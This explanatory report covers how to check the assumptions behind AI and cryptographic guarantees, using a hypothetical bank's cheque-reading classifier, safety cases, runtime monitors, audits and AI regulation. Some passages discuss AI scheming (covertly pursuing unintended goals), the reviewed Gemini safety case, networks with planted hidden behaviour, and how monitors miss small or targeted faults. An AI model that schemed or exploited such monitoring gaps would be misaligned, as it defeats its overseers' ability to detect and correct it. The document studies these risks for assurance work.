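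*Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) says that the problems behind HAWK had received less scrutiny than those behind two competing schemes. But schemes with a longer record can also have weaknesses. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms, though NIST's post-quantum standards are not among them. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they have moved up the replacement of their own systems to the first half of 2027.

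AI has not changed the theorems. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) explains that the standard definitions of security already cover any efficient attacker, including an AI system. But it is now less certain that the problems the theorems assume to be hard really are hard, so δ has grown while ε has stayed the same.

BB84's security proof does not assume that any mathematical problem is hard, so an attack like the one on HAWK could not break it. Omohundro complained in 2024 that most cryptography had an unknown vulnerability to AI and that hardly anyone used methods with unconditional proofs. The December statement supports the first part of his complaint. QKD is one of the methods he wanted people to use more, but past attacks on it show that an attacker can target the equipment instead.

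AI can also find errors in proofs. One scheme in CryptanalysisBench, KINDI, omitted a standard safety check because its designers had published a proof that the check was unnecessary. A model found that a step in the proof was false and used the error to recover the secret key. A proof checker would probably have rejected that step, so AI provers could help prevent this kind of failure.

The models broke 14 full-strength schemes for which Fluri and colleagues had generally found no published practical attack. Two had design flaws, two had gaps in their specification, and in ten the code contradicted the specification. Similarly, most bugs in the verified systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied were outside the part that had a proof.

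Defenders can run the same searches before they release a system, and Anthropic presents its work on HAWK as an example. Defenders have an advantage if they search first and can fix what they find, but they also have to check the results. The same model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the improved attack was correct.

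Searches of this kind are easiest for digital systems, because an AI model can run millions of trials on a copy. Finding a new flaw in a QKD receiver still takes a laboratory, a laser and the receiver itself. AI systems match their descriptions more closely than optical hardware does because they are digital, but this also lets attackers look for the remaining differences much faster.

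## How can the assumptions behind an AI guarantee be checked in deployment?

A hypothetical bank lets customers deposit cheques by photographing them. A neural network on rented computers reads each handwritten digit, and the bank installs a new version of the network every month. For each digit, a certifier like Murray's tries to show that no small change to the picture could change the label. Digits without a certificate go to a clerk. In this example, the bank's classifier performs as well as the one Murray tested, which read 98.40% of test digits correctly and had certificates for 95.50% of them.

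### What the bank's certificate assumes

The bank's guarantee assumes a world where nobody alters a photograph by more than a distance r. The system description specifies a particular network running at a particular numerical precision under standard rounding rules. The guaranteed property is that an altered photograph gets the same label as the original.

| Part | Assumption | Evidence for it | What remains open |
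|---|---|---|---|
| World | Nobody changes a picture by more than r | None from the certificate | Larger changes that look natural to people |
| System description | The rented machine runs the certified network | The provider's word, or a signed record from the processor | Whether to trust whoever made the record |
| System description | The arithmetic follows standard rounding rules at the certified precision | Test runs on the machine | Whether tomorrow's machine is the same |
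| System description | The certifier makes no mistakes | A machine-checked theorem | About 2,000 lines of unverified code |
| Property | The label of an unaltered picture is right | 98.40% accuracy on test digits | Whether customers write like the people in the test set |

The evidence is strongest for the theorem and weakest for the assumed limit on what attackers can do. Customers control the photographs, so the classifier has to accept whatever they send, much as Bob's receiver has to accept whatever light arrives.

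Renting the computers adds another party to trust. Rescorla (2026) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that anyone who uses a hosted model has to trust the provider to return appropriate answers. Some processors can sign a record of the program they have loaded, which lets the bank trust the processor's maker instead of the provider's staff. In the survey by Gekker and colleagues, protected hardware for running AI models ranked fourth in importance, five places above formal verification.

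### Safety cases and defeaters

A table like this is the start of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specified use and setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system.

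A safety argument starts with a top claim, such as "the cheque reader is safe enough for deposits under £500", and splits it into smaller claims, each with evidence attached. A defeater is a doubt that could undermine a claim. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) judges defeaters by whether they specify what might be wrong, where in the argument the problem lies, and why it might arise. One of its examples concerns a car's cruise control that uses radar and machine learning. The defeater identified the system and the claim well enough but gave only a generic reason, which was that the system might fail unpredictably because nobody had analysed how it worked inside.

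The bank could write a more specific one:

- What: a certificate may be false on the rented machine.
- Where: the claim that the machine follows standard rounding rules.
- Why: the provider may switch to software that replaces extremely small numbers with zero, as TensorFlow does.

The bank can then find evidence that removes the doubt, narrow the claim, or estimate the remaining risk and accept it openly. Writing a doubt down does not settle it, as the failed Clavis2 patch shows: the proof behind it stated the assumption that turned out to be false.

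Some assumptions are false from the start because every model is a simplification. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, recommend listing these simplifications and showing that each is "true enough" for the decision. Murray's theorem does this for the simplification that the network's numbers are exact, by including limits on rounding errors.

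### A published safety case and its reviewers

In a published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Tests suggested that Gemini did not have both.

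*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outside researchers, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised the safety case for its clear structure and its openness about some of the reasons its argument might fail, but they found serious gaps.

The case left unclear whether the "model" included tools, long-term memory or filters. It covered "internal deployment" without specifying which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use the model, or for what. It also left defeaters unresolved without estimating the risk they posed.

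A central premise was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers countered with two accidents that required no stealth. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both accidents happened at other companies, so they refute the general premise but do not show that Google's controls would fail.

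The reviewers thought the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. The bank's 98.40% figure has the same problem because it describes a test set, not the bank's customers.

It was unclear whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and the reviewers judged it by the stricter standard. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' natural bias toward finding it safe. But their criticisms of missing definitions do not depend on either choice and are easy to check against the published text.

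### Testing the system that actually runs

The simplest way to check the system description is to send test pictures to the deployed classifier rather than to a laboratory copy. A few pictures would have exposed the hidden behaviour in the networks that Szász and colleagues built, but only if the networks were running in an environment that triggered it.

The bank should compare scores rather than labels, because comparing labels would miss subtler problems, such as the larger rounding errors in Murray's altered digit classifier, which barely changed its accuracy. For a small network, the bank can separately calculate the exact gap between the two highest scores. Murray's term E₁ limits how far rounding can move that gap. If the exact gap is 0.600 and E₁ is 0.001, a gap of 0.603 from the rented machine proves that the certificate's description of the arithmetic is wrong.

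Passing the test proves much less. If 3,000 randomly chosen pictures all pass, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 pictures of that kind would fail. But an attacker does not choose pictures at random, and no number of tests covers every picture within distance r. The theorem uses its other rounding term to cover those pictures. The test also assumes that real cheques go to the same kind of machine as test pictures, and that the provider treats the two the same way.

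Outside tests of large models have often used a version earlier than the released one. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of an Anthropic model and Apollo Research tested a pre-deployment snapshot. Anthropic itself then compared their findings with its own results for the snapshots and the final versions. The outside tests are useful evidence, but their results apply to the released model only if Anthropic's comparison was sound.

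### What outside testers need to see

To check the bank's certificate, an outsider would need the network, the certifier, the settings of the rented machine and permission to run tests on it. Someone who could only submit pictures and read the labels might find a false certificate by luck but could not check the bound.

There is good evidence that reviewers with access to non-public material find real problems. In May 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) saw non-public material and found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the risk, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this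 on other evidence, including its own tests.

Outsiders still depend on what an AI company shows them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four levels of assurance for audits of the most capable AI developers. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company at the lowest level, which the paper describes as the best current practice. They can rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

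Auditors who have access still have to work out what to measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Auditors, like the evaluators of QKD products, can only try the attacks they think of.

### Can a monitor tell when an assumption fails?

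The bank wants to detect when somebody alters a picture by more than r, but it cannot measure the change directly because it never sees the original picture. If it asked for the paper cheque and photographed it again, differences in light and angle could easily exceed r. The bank cannot rely on the certificate to detect alterations either, because altered pictures can also have one.

A consequence of the assumptions is easier to monitor than the assumptions themselves. Suppose a bank claims that its classifier misreads at most 2% of digits, and a clerk checks a random sample against the paper cheques. The bank can then use a betting test like the one that *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) develops for controllers.

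The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the claim. Each misread digit multiplies its wealth by 1.98, and each correct one by 0.98. If exactly 2% are wrong, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 1.98 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 1,

so the wealth has no tendency to grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the probability of its ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. The bank can sound an alarm at 20 and know that the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. If the error rate rises to 5%, the alarm will come after roughly 200 checked digits on average. At 3%, it will take more than 3,000.

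Giacobbe and colleagues applied the method to certificates for systems such as heating and water tanks. Each certificate uses a number that should fall on average at every step, and the monitor bets that it does not.

| Change to the system | Runs in which the alarm sounded, by type of monitor |
|---|---|
| A controller lost 20% of its corrective signal | 50 of 50 for all three |
| The same controller lost 5% | 12 to 19 of 50 |
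| A building lost 8% of its heating | 50 of 50 for one, none for the other two |
| Water tanks had occasional bursts, at the lower rate tested | None of 50 for any |

The certificate's condition failed in all of these settings. The absence of an alarm from a monitor is therefore weak evidence that an assumption holds, especially if the fault is small or rare. The three monitors differed only in how they weighted past observations, and the one that detected the heating fault gave more weight to those from similar states of the building.

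The bank is most vulnerable to a targeted attack. If somebody alters one cheque in a million, the error rate will barely change and the clerk will probably never see that cheque. According to Rescorla, the usual practice with AI agents is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. The bank could do the same by having a clerk read every cheque above a certain amount.

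A monitor also depends on assumptions. The bank's monitor requires a truly random sample and a clerk who reads correctly. Monitors for controllers require accurate readings of the system's state and a known limit on how far the monitored number can fall in one step. More generally, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that a monitor is valid only if it correctly translates physical and neural states into the events it checks. A faulty sensor can give both the controller and the monitor wrong readings.

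Another approach is to check the certificate while the system runs. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, verify a controller's certificate only for the region it might enter next, without access to the controller. This avoids searching every possible state, but the check covers only a limited time ahead. The bank already does something similar when it certifies each digit on arrival, which takes milliseconds.

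### When does a change void the certificate?

A certificate for one version of a network does not apply to an updated version. Other changes are less obvious, and their effect on the guarantee depends on what the proof covers.

| Change | Effect on the bank's guarantee | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New network weights | Every certificate lapses | Recalculate the network's sensitivity and rounding limits, then certify again |
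| Lower numerical precision | The rounding limits no longer apply | Recalculate them; Murray's method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic |
| New processor or library at the same precision | Certificates survive if the rounding rules still hold | Repeat the tests of the rounding rules |
| New way of cropping or scaling photographs | Certificates still apply to the pictures that the network receives, but r may cover different changes to the original photograph | Measure accuracy again and reconsider r |
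| A newly published attack | An assumption may be false although nothing has changed | Reopen the relevant defeater |

The third row would be different for a certificate from bound propagation, which depends on the order of operations. A new processor, or even a new batch size, could invalidate the certificate.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar rule for audits. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one fails, because a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Anthropic made some use of this idea in its 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, which claimed to cover future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The Google DeepMind case had no such conditions. Its reviewers considered this a fundamental concern,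 because the case assumes that the model lacks awareness of its situation, an ability developers are working to improve since it makes models more useful.

The rule works only if somebody notices the change. If the provider replaces a processor without telling the bank, the old certificates will stay in use until a test happens to reveal the difference.

Rechecking also has to keep up with updates to the model. This is easy for a small classifier, since certifying 10,000 pictures at a few milliseconds each takes at most a minute or two. But the review of Google DeepMind's case took three months. If that model had been updated every month, the reviewed version would have been three updates out of date by the time the review finished.

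### What developers and regulators require

The strictest US rule on outside checks is a state law, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Signed in July 2026, it is the first to require developers of the most capable models to hire independent auditors, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the act applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million and the yearly audits begin in January 2028. The auditors check whether the company complies with the act, which is different from checking whether a technical guarantee holds.

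California and New York have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. In September 2026, California added a register of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports.

At the federal level, there are only promises of external audits. In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

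The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to monitor them after sale and to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. However, an amendment has delayed most of these duties until 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

| Check | Nearest requirement or pledge | What it leaves open |
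|---|---|---|
| Testing the deployed build | Developers' own safety policies say when they will test, including after deployment | Whether the tested version, precision and hardware match those in use |
| Outside testers | Illinois audits from 2028; the six companies' pledge | Whether auditors examine the assumptions behind a technical claim |
| Monitoring | EU duty to monitor high-risk systems | Whether the monitoring covers a proof's assumptions |
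| Voiding a guarantee | EU reassessment after a substantial modification; a new transparency report in Illinois | Whether a change of precision or processor counts |

The Illinois entry in the last row comes from *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*, which describes the bill as the legislature passed it. None of these laws or pledges, as summarized, requires a developer to state the numerical precision and hardware for which a guarantee holds, or to withdraw the guarantee if either changes.

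Most of the rules would not cover the bank anyway. The American rules apply to developers of the largest models, and the EU's original list of high-risk uses includes systems that score borrowers but not systems that read cheques. Banking supervisors may impose duties of their own. For anything those duties leave out, the bank has to rely on its contract, which could specify the numerical precision and the type of processor, require notice before either changes, and allow tests on the machines that read its customers' cheques.
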